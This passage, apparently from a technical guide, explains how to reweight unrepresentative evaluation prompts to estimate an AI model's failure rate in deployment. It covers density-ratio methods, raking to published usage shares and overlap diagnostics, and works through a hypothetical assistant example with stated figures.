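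Estimating the mix of topics in deployment takes far fewer random prompts than estimating a rare failure rate by counting failures. Suppose the assistant's developer lets the evaluator label the topics of 400 random deployment prompts. The estimated health share then has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the failure rates for the three topics are known, uncertainty about the mix adds a standard error of only 0.06 points to the overall estimate of 1.5%. If the evaluator instead graded fresh responses to the same 400 prompts, they would find about six failures, and the standard error would be 0.6 points. However, only the estimate from the mix depends on ignorability. An evaluator who can do both should, although six failures can only reveal a large error and can't distinguish a rate of 1.5% from one of 2.1%.

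Graded deployment cases also let an evaluator weight on the covariates and the outcome together, using p_T(x, L)/p_S(x, L), which doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights of this kind from a small amount of weakly labeled target data, but uses them to train classifiers. An evaluator with 400 graded cases would have six failures from which to learn how deployment failures differ from volunteered ones.

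### Matching published usage figures

In the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into more than 30 types of output. Explanations make up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Anthropic also labels conversations as work, personal or coursework. It releases monthly figures for chat and Cowork (a product for longer tasks) together, and for direct API traffic separately. An earlier release gives shares by country, with the US at 21.6% of Claude.ai use, and publishes the underlying dataset openly. An outsider who evaluates Claude could therefore try to match their evaluation data to Claude's usage by purpose, country, product and month.

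The output types are the most detailed of these figures, but matching them is risky because they describe what Claude produced, and covariates have to be recorded before the outcome is known. About 7% of conversations have no identifiable output, and some of those may be refusals, which could be failures or correct behavior depending on the grading rule. An evaluator who weights on output type may therefore be adjusting for the outcome they want to measure. The purpose of a conversation is safer to use because it depends mainly on the user.

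A label must mean the same thing in the deployment data and the evaluation set. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) says it produces such measures by asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts. An outsider has to ask the same questions about the evaluation set, preferably using the same model. Suppose the assistant's developer publishes a health share of 20% that includes diet and fitness questions, but the evaluator counts those as everyday advice. If diet and fitness questions make up 8% of deployment, the correct shares under the evaluator's labels are 20% coding, 68% advice and 12% health, and the estimated failure rate is 1.26% instead of 1.5%.

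The published shares are also shares of conversations. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session for the same task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has one human prompt. Shares of conversations can therefore differ greatly from shares of replies, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate per reply needs the number of turns for each kind of conversation.

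Finally, these figures cover only Claude, and users of other companies' assistants may want different things. Some figures cover only part of Claude's use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. An evaluator could use those shares if T is research use, but they would be wrong for the general public.

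### Why the target needs a date

Usage can change substantially within months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% between Anthropic's November 2025 and February 2026 samples, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19%. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because the February sample covered a single week that overlapped with academic breaks (Anthropic, March 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the coursework share fell by 12 points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points elsewhere.

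Anthropic now samples continuously, and its data show that use varies enough from day to day to make a one-day sample misleading. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. People also ask more medical questions and write less business correspondence on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

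The hypothetical assistant fails 3.5 percentage points more often on health prompts than on coding prompts, so each percentage point of deployment that moves from coding to health adds 0.035 points to the overall failure rate. A 7-point error in the weights in that direction would change the estimate by about 0.25 points, a sixth of its value.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how far the wording of prompts drifts. They split the opening English messages in WildChat into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024, and also grouped them by user and by place. They compared the groups using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average, prompts from different periods 0.54, and prompts from different groups of users 0.61. Prompts from different places, such as California,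 Paris and Tokyo, scored 0.05. Periods that were further apart differed more.

WildChat's users are volunteers, so some of this drift may reflect changes in who took part rather than in how people use chatbots. A MAUVE score can't be converted into a weight or a failure rate, and neither can the paper's most prominent number, an average "loss" of 73%. Seegmiller and Preum trained one model on prompts from one group and a second on prompts from the group under test, then had GPT-4o judge their replies. The first model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which shows the advantage of training on matching prompts rather than a 73% fall in quality. The result was fairly close across periods, with 44% losses and 37% wins, but the first model lost about 88% of comparisons across user groups and places.

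An evaluator should therefore record the target's dates, product, countries and unit along with its shares. In the sample prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts tended to be longer and to have more explicit formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. These patterns suggest some covariates.

### Turning text into covariates

#### Topic labels and embeddings

The simplest covariate is a topic label, which a language model can assign. It is easy to inspect, and an outsider can match it to published topic shares. The label is still a valid covariate when some cases are mislabeled, as long as the same labeler processes both sets, because its mistakes then depend only on the text. But the mistakes make the label less precise, and an imprecise label may leave out something that affects failure, as the topic "health" left out urgency.

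An embedding keeps more of the text. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a prompt, so that similar prompts have similar lists. These lists can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an evaluator usually has to shorten them, for instance by keeping the few dozen combinations of numbers that vary most across prompts, or by grouping the prompts into clusters and using each prompt's cluster as its topic.

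The numbers that remain after shortening an embedding may still be irrelevant to failure. Suppose the web page where volunteers type adds a fixed line to every prompt. That line distinguishes S from T perfectly, so no volunteered prompt looks like a deployment prompt, and every weight is zero. The evaluator should delete such artifacts before computing embeddings. Other irrelevant differences, such as punctuation habits, are harder to notice.

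#### User-defined slices

Users can instead choose the relevant differences by hand. In *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2021), they write "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no tests of an input. For the assistant, these might test whether a prompt mentions a drug, contains code or describes something happening right now. Mandoline then estimates weights from the answers alone. A test can abstain when it doesn't apply. Users can also state how often they expect each test to be wrong, and Mandoline adjusts for those errors when fitting the weights.

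The approach depends on the user thinking of the right tests. Chen, Goel and colleagues show that the bias from missing tests depends on relevant properties that no slice captures and that are distributed differently in S and T among cases with the same slice answers. In the example with routine and urgent health prompts, urgency is such a property, and a perfect test for it would raise the estimate from 1.5% to 2.1%.

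In one experiment by Chen, Goel and colleagues, adding a few slices changed the estimate drastically. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The target was HANS, a dataset full of misleading pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The source consisted of ordinary pairs plus 1% of HANS. With a single slice for shared words, the estimated accuracy was off by 16.9 percentage points on average. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. A final slice, taken from a classifier trained to distinguish source from target, reduced it to 0.6 points. Without knowing the true accuracy, as the researchers did, an evaluator could not tell from the estimates alone that the earlier sets of slices were inadequate.

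### Using a classifier to estimate the weights

With individual prompts from both sets, the evaluator can pool them, mark each with its origin, and train a classifier to predict the chance that a prompt with covariates x came from deployment. Call this chance P(T|x), and let P(S|x) = 1 − P(T|x). If the pool has n_S evaluation prompts and n_T deployment prompts, Bayes' rule gives

P(T|x)/P(S|x) = [n_T · p_T(x)] / [n_S · p_S(x)],

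and therefore

w(x) = [P(T|x)/P(S|x)] · (n_S/n_T).

The last factor, n_S/n_T, removes the effect of the two sample sizes. If the developer pools the 10,000 volunteered prompts with 40,000 ungraded deployment prompts, this factor is 1/4.

| Kind of prompt | From evaluation set | From deployment | Chance of coming from deployment | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 8,000 | 57.1% | 4/3 | 1/3 |
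| Everyday advice | 3,500 | 24,000 | 87.3% | 48/7 | 12/7 |
| Health | 500 | 8,000 | 94.1% | 16 | 4 |

These are the same weights as before, so with three topics the classifier adds nothing to simple division. But it can handle embeddings, length, language and user group together, using standard software. Volunteered prompts that also appear in the deployment log should stay in the log, since they are part of T.

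The formula requires calibrated probabilities, so among prompts that get a score of 90%, for example, nine tenths should come from deployment. Many classifiers rank prompts well but give scores that are too extreme, and near 100% a small error in the probability causes a large error in the weight. If the classifier gave health prompts a score of 98% instead of 94.1%, the odds would be 49 and the weight 12.25, about three times too high. The weighted failures would total 10 + 60 + 245 = 315 and the weights would sum to 14,125, giving a failure rate of 2.2% instead of 1.5%.

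The evaluator can catch this error by checking the average weight over the evaluation set, which should be about 1 but is 1.41 here, and by comparing the weighted health share of 43% with the 20% in the deployment log. To reduce the error, the evaluator can recalibrate the scores on held-out prompts, or use equal numbers of prompts from both sets, which moves the probabilities away from the extremes. With 10,000 prompts from each set, the correct score for health is 80%. If the score were off by about as much as before, at 84%, the weight would be 5.25.

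A flexible classifier can also memorize which prompts came from which set. It then gives every evaluation prompt a near-zero probability of coming from deployment, and so a tiny weight. To avoid this, the evaluator should train the classifier on one part of the data and compute weights for another. The classifier that separates the sets best does not necessarily give the best weights, because it may rely on irrelevant details.

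If the two sets are very different, the classifier may give every prompt a probability close to 0 or 1. Kimura and Hino describe a 2020 method for this situation, telescoping density ratio estimation. It makes each comparison easier by creating a chain of intermediate datasets between S and T, estimating the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiplying the results. But the chain provides no information about how the system handles prompts that volunteers never sent.

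### Fitting the weights directly

Other methods skip the probabilities and choose weights that make the evaluation set resemble deployment. They differ in how they measure the resemblance.

#### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching tries to give the weighted evaluation set the same average features as the deployment sample. If φ(x) is a list of features, it chooses the weights w_i that minimize

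‖ (1/n_S) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_T) Σ φ(x_j) ‖²,

where i runs over evaluation prompts and j over deployment prompts. The weights must be nonnegative, and in practice the evaluator also sets an upper limit and keeps their average near 1.

Kimura and Hino point out that matching a few averages may not give the true ratio even with unlimited data. For example, a set of medium-length prompts can have the same average length as a mixture of very short and very long ones. The kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two prompts, solves this problem in principle because it lets the method match a very large or infinite list of features without writing them out. A Gaussian kernel covers all the moments of the distribution, including averages, spreads and correlations.

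The method needs no model of how the ratio depends on x, and the calculation is a standard quadratic program. But the evaluator has to choose the kernel's width, which determines how close two prompts must be to count as similar. The basic method gives weights only for the prompts it was fitted on, which makes it hard to compare widths using held-out prompts. It also needs the similarity between every pair of evaluation prompts, which is 100 million numbers for a set of 10,000.

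#### KLIEP

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, fits a function r(x) so that r(x)p_S(x) comes close to p_T(x). It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

E_T[log(p_T(x)/(r(x)p_S(x)))] = E_T[log(p_T(x)/p_S(x))] − E_T[log r(x)].

The first term on the right does not involve r, so the method maximizes the average of log r(x) over the deployment prompts, while keeping the average of r(x) over the evaluation prompts at 1. A common choice is the log-linear form, r(x) proportional to exp(δ·φ(x)), with one coefficient in δ for each feature. The objective is then

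E_T[δ·φ(x)] − log E_S[exp(δ·φ(x))],

which has no misleading local maxima. At the solution, the weighted evaluation set has the same feature averages as deployment. Mandoline uses an extension of this method, with slices as the features.

KLIEP's weights can't be negative, and the evaluator can use the same objective on held-out prompts to choose between models of the weights. However, the logarithm of r(x) falls without limit as r(x) approaches zero, so KLIEP avoids giving any deployment prompt a very small weight. A few odd deployment prompts, such as spam, can therefore have a large effect on the fit. The exponential form can also give extreme weights to unusual evaluation prompts, such as a very long one when length is a feature.

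#### Least squares

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, minimizes the squared difference between r(x) and the true ratio, averaged over the source:

½E_S[(r(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_S[r(x)²] − E_T[r(x)] + a constant.

The true ratio w(x) drops out of the terms that depend on r(x), because E_S[r(x)w(x)] = E_T[r(x)]. Both averages in those terms are easy to compute from the data. For health prompts in the example, the objective is ½ × 0.05 × r² − 0.20 × r, which is lowest at r = 4.

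The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that the weights be nonnegative. If r is a sum of fixed features with adjustable coefficients, and the objective penalizes large coefficients, solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients. This is fast, so the evaluator can try many settings. Some weights may be negative, and evaluators usually set those to zero. A heavy penalty makes the weights too similar, so the estimate stays close to the uncorrected one.

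A light penalty creates the opposite problem. In a region with deployment prompts but no evaluation prompts, raising r lowers the second term of the objective and leaves the first unchanged. A flexible model can therefore predict very large ratios there, which may also inflate its ratios for the nearest evaluation prompts.

A bounded alternative is the relative weight, which Kimura and Hino describe:

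w_λ(x) = p_T(x) / [(1 − λ)p_S(x) + λp_T(x)],

with λ between 0 and 1. It can never exceed 1/λ, and least squares can fit it directly by averaging r(x)² over a blend of the two sets. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the example change from 1/3, 12/7 and 4 to 0.36, 1.6 and 3.08. After division by the sum of the weights, the estimated failure rate is 1.38%. Raising each weight to a power below 1 has a similar effect, and square roots would bring the estimate down to 1.14%.

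Kimura and Hino discuss these variants mainly as ways to stabilize training, where some bias in the weights can be worth accepting for lower variance. In an evaluation, that bias directly affects the reported failure rate. In the example, it lowers the rate because the bounded weights give less weight to the health prompts that volunteers under-supplied. An evaluator who uses bounded weights should report λ and show how the estimate changes as λ approaches zero.

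#### The Riesz loss

Statisticians who work on causal inference use nearly the same objective under another name. The Riesz representation theorem implies that, given sufficient overlap, a single weight function satisfies

E_S[w(x)f(x)] = E_T[f(x)]

for every function f with finite variance. That function is the importance weight, and it minimizes the Riesz loss, E_S[r(x)²] − 2E_T[r(x)]. This is twice the LSIF objective without the constant, so for a single deployment failure rate the two methods are the same.

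The Riesz version is more general because the evaluator can replace E_T[r(x)] with another linear quantity. For example, to estimate the difference in failure rate between two deployments, the evaluator would use E_T1[r(x)] − E_T2[r(x)] and obtain one set of weights for the difference, some of them negative. Neural networks and decision trees can also minimize the loss, but they are prone to the runaway ratios described above.

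Imperfect weights can still give a correct failure rate. Let m(x) be the chance of failure given x. Under ignorability, the estimate with weights r(x) has an expected error of E_S[r(x)m(x)] − E_T[m(x)], so the weights only need to match the average of m, not every feature of the prompts. If punctuation doesn't affect failure, for example, the weights can ignore it. The evaluator doesn't know m in advance, but can prioritize features that plausibly affect it, such as topic, length and urgency.

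### Raking to published shares

An evaluator who has access only to published shares of deployment traffic has no deployment prompts to train a classifier on. If the shares cover every combination of covariates, the evaluator can still calculate each weight by dividing the deployment share by the evaluation share. More often, a developer publishes each covariate's shares separately, such as by topic and by language, but not the share of health prompts in each language. Raking, a form of calibration weighting from survey statistics, adjusts the weights to match one covariate's shares at a time and repeats until the weighted evaluation data match all the published shares.

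Suppose the assistant's developer reports the usual topic shares and that 60% of deployment prompts are in English. For each topic, the table gives the number of prompts in English, then in other languages.

| Kind of prompt | Evaluation set | After matching topic | After matching language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4,200 / 1,800 | 1,400 / 600 | 1,120 / 960 |
| Everyday advice | 2,800 / 700 | 4,800 / 1,200 | 3,840 / 1,920 |
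| Health | 325 / 175 | 1,300 / 700 | 1,040 / 1,120 |
| All | 7,325 / 2,675 | 7,500 / 2,500 | 6,000 / 4,000 |

The first step multiplies the topic weights by 1/3, 12/7 and 4. English then makes up 75% of the weighted set, so the second step multiplies the weights of English prompts by 60/75 = 0.8 and the others by 40/25 = 1.6. This shifts the topic shares slightly, leaving health at 21.6% instead of the target 20%. After one more round of both steps, every share is within 0.1 percentage points of its target. If language makes no difference to the failure rate within a topic, the estimate is still 1.5%.

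Each final weight is a topic factor times a language factor. Log-linear KLIEP would give the same weights with topics and languages as its features. Its objective depends on the deployment prompts only through their average features, and the published shares provide those averages.

The product form also assumes that T has the same association between topic and language as S, which separate shares for the two covariates can't confirm. Suppose that 6 of the 325 English health prompts fail, as do 14 of the 175 in other languages. Raking estimates that about 52% of deployment health prompts are not in English and that the overall failure rate is 1.7%. But the published shares are also consistent with a rate of 1.1%, if all the health prompts are in English, or 2.3%, if none are. Publishing the share of health prompts in English would remove this ambiguity.

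Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, tested a version of raking called target-weighted cross-validation. They studied models that predict a quantity across a map from measurements at scattered sites, and the sites, like volunteers, are often unrepresentative. They choose weights that satisfy

Σ w_i g(x_i) = m, with Σ w_i = 1,

where g(x_i) records the categories that a test case belongs to and m lists their shares in the target area. The categories covered environmental conditions and the distance to the nearest training site, since predictions get harder with distance.

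Brenning and Suesse ran simulations in which they knew the true error. Raking and classifier-based weights both gave estimates close to it whether the sites were random, clustered or concentrated in one type of environment, but only when the test cases covered the full range of target conditions. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error for clustered and concentrated sites. Raking on a few covariates removed most of the bias. Adding finer categories and irrelevant covariates hardly changed the average error but left much less usable information in the sample.

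Brenning and Suesse also applied the method to 503 air-quality stations in Germany, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Weighting produced estimates of prediction error 15% to 35% lower than those from other methods. They interpret this as a correction, because pollution varies more in cities. That is plausible, but nobody has the measurements from the whole country needed to check it.

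Raking makes the weighted set match the chosen shares, but a large error can remain, as it did in the Census Bureau's vaccination survey. The evaluator can check the weights better by leaving one known share out of the raking and seeing whether the weighted set reproduces it. If it doesn't, the evaluator should add that covariate to the raking. A match is some evidence that the weights capture the deployment mix, but it doesn't show whether volunteered failures resemble other failures.

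### How the methods compare

Chen, Goel and colleagues tested most of these methods on tasks where they knew the target accuracy. The table gives the average absolute error of each accuracy estimate, in percentage points.

| Method | Blurry photos | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs, three answers | Sentence pairs, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
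| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| uLSIF | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

In the first two tasks, the researchers created the shift themselves by increasing the share of blurry photos from 1% to 30% and changing how often comments mentioned groups such as women. Mandoline's slices recorded exactly these properties, an advantage that evaluators of volunteered data rarely have. Even so, an ordinary classifier did better on the comments. When the researchers replaced the official labels for the comments with simple keyword tests, such as whether "male", "man" or "men" appears, Mandoline's error was still only 0.10 points.

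The sentence-pair tasks are closer to an evaluator's situation, because the source and target were separate datasets that differed in many ways. Mandoline's slices for these tasks used the model's predicted answer and its uncertainty. Its estimates were better on average, and when the task had three possible answers, its largest error across eight models was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for the other methods. With two possible answers, the other three methods were worse than no weighting. They used the models' full text features while Mandoline used slices, so the choice of covariates may explain more of the difference than the objective does.

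An evaluator with a deployment log might therefore begin with a classifier on a few covariates that plausibly affect failure, then check whether uLSIF or KLIEP gives a similar rate. A large disagreement is a warning that the weights depend on the fitting method, but agreement is less informative because all the methods can miss the same unrecorded factor. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments from 2016 in which importance-weighted estimates consistently underestimated the expected error. The sentence-pair results were for models that make mistakes far more often than the hypothetical assistant. Even on the easier version, Mandoline's average error of 1.6 points is larger than the assistant's failure rate of 1.5%.

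## Checking overlap and how much information is left

Before reporting a weighted failure rate, the evaluator has to check which parts of deployment the evaluation set covers and how many cases the estimate effectively depends on. Weighting can't make up for kinds of prompts that volunteers never sent, and giving five prompts more weight doesn't make them as informative as five hundred.

### Missing and thin overlap

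Overlap is missing when a kind of case occurs in deployment but never appears in the evaluation set. It is thin when a kind of case appears in the evaluation set so rarely that each example of it gets a very large weight.

Suppose that 10% of the hypothetical assistant's deployment is agentic use, in which the assistant carries out a task with tools such as a browser, and the other 90% has the usual mix of topics. If the volunteers' website offers only text chat, it cannot collect agentic prompts, so overlap is missing. If the site offers tools and volunteers send 5 agentic prompts in addition to the other 10,000, overlap is thin. Each agentic prompt then has a weight of about 200, so a single failure among them would add 2 percentage points to the estimate, more than the whole 1.5%. If none of the 5 fails, agentic use adds nothing to the estimate.

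More volunteers would help when overlap is thin, because the estimate is then right on average but can be far off in any one sample. When overlap is missing, the estimate may be stable but describes only part of deployment, and more volunteers from the same site would not fix that.

The evaluator may not be able to tell from the data alone whether agentic prompts are rare in the source or absent from it. Finding none among 10,000 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that they make up less than 0.03% of the source, so their weight could be anywhere from about 330 to infinity. The written account of the selection mechanism is a better guide because it records whether volunteers had any way to submit such a prompt.

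### Checking the weights

#### Covariate balance

The evaluator should first compare the weighted evaluation set with deployment on each covariate. Dividing each difference in means by the covariate's standard deviation puts prompt length and topic shares on the same scale. As with raking, the comparison should include features and combinations that the evaluator didn't use to fit the weights, such as the share of health prompts that are long.

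If an imbalance remains after weighting, overlap may be missing. No set of weights can raise the agentic share from zero to 10%.

The average weight can reveal the same problem. Before any rescaling, the correct weights average to the share of deployment that the source covers. With agentic use missing, the weights for coding, advice and health would be 0.3, 1.54 and 3.6, and their average would be 0.9. Poor calibration also moves the average, so an average below 1 can warn of a gap in coverage but doesn't reliably measure its size. Raking and KLIEP force the average to be 1, which hides the gap.

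#### Largest weights

The evaluator should then read the prompts with the largest weights. Some will be ordinary prompts of a kind volunteers rarely send, and others will have large weights because of an artifact, such as odd formatting.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights. They suggest treating a sample as large enough once the expected value of this ratio, over repeated samples, falls below a threshold such as 1%. In the running example, the ratio is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. Adding the 5 agentic prompts raises it to 2%.

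#### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarizes all the weights in one number:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals the number of cases if every weight is the same. In the running example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 18,952, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/18,952 = 5,276. Weighting therefore loses nearly half of the information. Adding the 5 agentic prompts would reduce the effective sample size to 464, because they would carry a tenth of the total weight.

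For rare failures, applying the formula to the failures alone is more useful. The 85 failures have weights that sum to 150 and squared weights that sum to 426, so they carry about as much information as 150²/426 = 53 equally weighted failures. A rate based on 53 failures is much less certain than one might expect from 5,276 cases.

#### The Pareto tail index

The largest weights in a sample may be much smaller than the largest in the source. The Pareto tail index, k, estimates how quickly large weights become rare, and so how likely a bigger sample is to contain far larger ones. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) calculates k by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest min(n/5, 3√n) weights, which is the largest 300 for n = 10,000 prompts.

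*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives thresholds for interpreting k. Weighted estimates are very stable when k is below 1/3, and the weights have finite variance when k is below 1/2. Estimates are still usable when k is between 1/2 and about 0.7 if the evaluator smooths the largest weights by replacing them with their expected values under the fitted distribution. Estimates and their error bars are unreliable when k is above 0.7.

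The index suits weights that vary continuously, such as those from a classifier trained on embeddings. It is useless for the three topic weights because the largest 300 all equal 4. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends checking the tail of the product of weight and outcome. With only 85 failures, most of the top 300 products would be zero, so the evaluator would do better to list the failures and their weights.

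#### Deployment cases unlike anything in the evaluation set

All the checks so far, apart from balance and the average weight, use only the prompts that volunteers sent. Finding the kinds of prompts they didn't send requires data from deployment. A developer with a log of deployment prompts can find the most similar evaluation prompt for each one, then read the deployment prompts whose closest match is still very different.

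A stricter test is whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the available data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) credits this test to King and Zeng. Predicting the outcome for a case outside the hull is extrapolation rather than interpolation. Few cases lie inside the hull when there are many covariates, so the test is practical only with a handful.

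Reading even a few hundred random deployment prompts is worthwhile. If the developer reads 400 and finds a counterpart in the evaluation set for each, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.75% of deployment prompts lack one.

### Why a high effective sample size does not prove overlap

If the evaluator deleted the 5 agentic prompts, the effective sample size would rise from 464 back to 5,276, even though the evaluator would know less about agentic use. The formula includes only cases in the evaluation set, so a missing group cannot lower the effective sample size.

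A high value can also mean that the weights correct too little. The table compares four ways of weighting the same 10,000 prompts, including the bounded weights from earlier with λ = 0.1 and the case where half of the health questions in deployment are urgent.

| Weights | Largest weight (average = 1) | Effective sample size | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 0.85% |
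| Topic, bounded | 3.3 | 5,958 | 1.38% |
| Topic | 4 | 5,276 | 1.5% |
| Topic and urgency | 10 | 4,264 | 2.1% |

If urgency matters as described, the true rate is 2.1%, and the method with the lowest effective sample size is the only correct one.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran into this problem on real data. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and tested whether they could use one model's logged responses to estimate how good other systems are. They weighted responses rather than prompts, and each weight was the probability that the new system would write a given response divided by the probability that the logged model would. For the three systems that differed from the logged model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Stabilizing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the weighted estimates put pairs of systems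 in the right order only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Stabilizing reduced the average error in estimated quality by 84%, but it could not add the missing responses. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region that contains 90% of what each new system would typically write. Landesberg and Narayan show that the standard error of a weighted estimate has a floor proportional to α/√(βn), where α is the target's share of cases in some region, β is the source's share, and n is the sample size. For the agentic prompts, α is 10% and βn is 5, so those 5 prompts limit precision regardless of what the evaluator does with the other 10,000.

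Besides poor coverage, unreliable response probabilities probably contributed to the bad rankings. An exact copy of the logged model should have had an effective sample size near 100% before stabilization, but it had 26%, which suggests that the probabilities were wrong. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh responses, which makes weights on responses unnecessary, but weights on prompts can have the same weakness.

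Chatterjee and Diaconis give an extreme example. Suppose there are a million kinds of prompt, all equally common in the source, but one kind makes up half of deployment. That kind has a weight of about 500,000, and the others each have a weight of about 1/2. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss the heavily weighted kind. If it does, all the observed weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 10,000, and the largest weight is a tiny share of the total, even though the estimate ignores half of deployment. The only sign of trouble is that the weights average 1/2 instead of 1.

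### Richer covariates and poorer overlap

Adding urgency to the covariates moved the estimate from 1.5% to 2.1%, but it also replaced the single weight of 4 for health questions with weights of 2.5 for routine ones and 10 for urgent ones. The failures now carry only as much information as about 33 equally weighted failures, down from 53, and the 12 urgent failures account for 57% of the estimated rate. This loss of information is reasonable for removing an error of 0.6 percentage points, but it grows as more covariates are added.

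*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes this trade-off precise for studies that compare treated and untreated people, and the same mathematics applies to deployment and evaluation prompts. Recording more covariates makes it more plausible that they include everything relevant to failure, which supports ignorability, although *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes exceptions where adjusting for a covariate introduces bias. But more covariates also make it easier to tell which set a prompt came from, and a prompt that could only have come from deployment has no counterpart in the evaluation set.

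D'Amour and colleagues examine what follows if overlap is strict, meaning that the density ratio stays within fixed limits. They prove that the average difference in covariate means between the two groups must then be small, and that the limit on this difference shrinks as covariates are added, unless the covariates are highly correlated. Suppose no importance weight exceeds 20, and that the covariates are independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the evaluation prompts. Then the average difference between a feature's share in deployment and in the evaluation set can be at most

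0.5 × √((20 − 1)/p),

where p is the number of features. With 4 features, this exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. With 500, it is less than 10 percentage points. An evaluator who weights on 500 such features and also assumes moderate weights is therefore assuming that volunteers were fairly representative to begin with.

The problem is less severe if selection depends on only a few of the features. If volunteering depends on topic and language alone, adding 500 irrelevant features leaves the true weights unchanged, although a classifier will estimate those weights less accurately. D'Amour and colleagues also describe weaker conditions that suffice if the researcher makes assumptions about the outcome. For instance, if the chance of failure depends on the prompt only through a short summary, overlap in that summary can be enough.

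This is another reason to choose covariates mainly for their relation to failure. Adjusting for a feature that strongly predicts who volunteers but is unrelated to failure, such as their web browser, worsens overlap without removing any bias.

### How large a sample the weights require

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, base their guarantees on the second moment of the weights, E_S[w²]. Because L is never more than 1, the variance of the weighted failure rate satisfies

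Var ≤ (E_S[w²] − E_T[L]²)/n.

The logarithm of E_S[w²] is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between T and S, a measure of how much they differ. In the running example, E_S[w²] is 1.895, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1.895 ≈ 5,276. If E_S[w²] is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee.

This bound must hold even for a system that fails on every prompt, so it is very loose when failures are rare. The exact variance replaces E_S[w²] with E_S[w²L]. In the example, E_S[w²L] is 0.043, about 44 times smaller than E_S[w²].

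Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance can greatly overstate the sample size needed. They show that under fairly general conditions the necessary and sufficient number of cases is roughly

n ≈ exp(KL(T‖S)), where KL(T‖S) = E_T[log w(X)].

KL(T‖S) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which KLIEP also uses, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For the three topics it is 0.38 nats, so the difference in topic mix is no obstacle. But the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the divergence, from about 1,100 at 7 nats to 3.3 million at 15.

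Small differences in many features can add up to a large divergence. If 100 independent yes-or-no features are each present in 50% of evaluation prompts and 70% of deployment prompts, each contributes only 0.08 nats, but together they contribute 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 cases. That figure is approximate because the logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 4 nats around its average, a factor of about 50. The variance bound is far more pessimistic, since E_S[w²] is about 2.8 million.

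The same example shows how thin overlap can go unnoticed. About 55% of deployment prompts have 70 or more of the features, but only about 1 in 25,000 evaluation prompts do, so an evaluation set of 10,000 prompts probably contains none. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated a mathematically equivalent case with up to a million draws. They found that the standard deviation estimated from the sample made the estimate look more accurate than it was, and that the largest weight's share of the total weight was a better guide to accuracy.

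These sample sizes are for estimates with a small absolute error. An error of 1 percentage point might be acceptable if the true rate is 30%, but not if it is 1.5%. To keep the error small relative to the rate, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace T with the distribution of deployment failures alone. In the running example, this raises the divergence from 0.38 to 5.1 nats and the required number of cases from about 1.5 to 160. A set of 160 cases would contain only one or two failures, so estimates are just starting to become meaningful at that size.

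Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that the relative error vanishes as samples grow exactly when w/(n × failure rate) approaches zero, where w is the weight of a typical deployment failure. This ratio is roughly the share of the estimate that would come from one such failure. For a health failure in the running example, it is 4/150, or 2.7%. Beh and colleagues also note that the expected number of failures in the sample must keep growing. A large sample with only three failures is therefore not enough, even if all the weights are equal.

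All of these results assume that the evaluator knows the correct weights. Errors in estimating them come on top.

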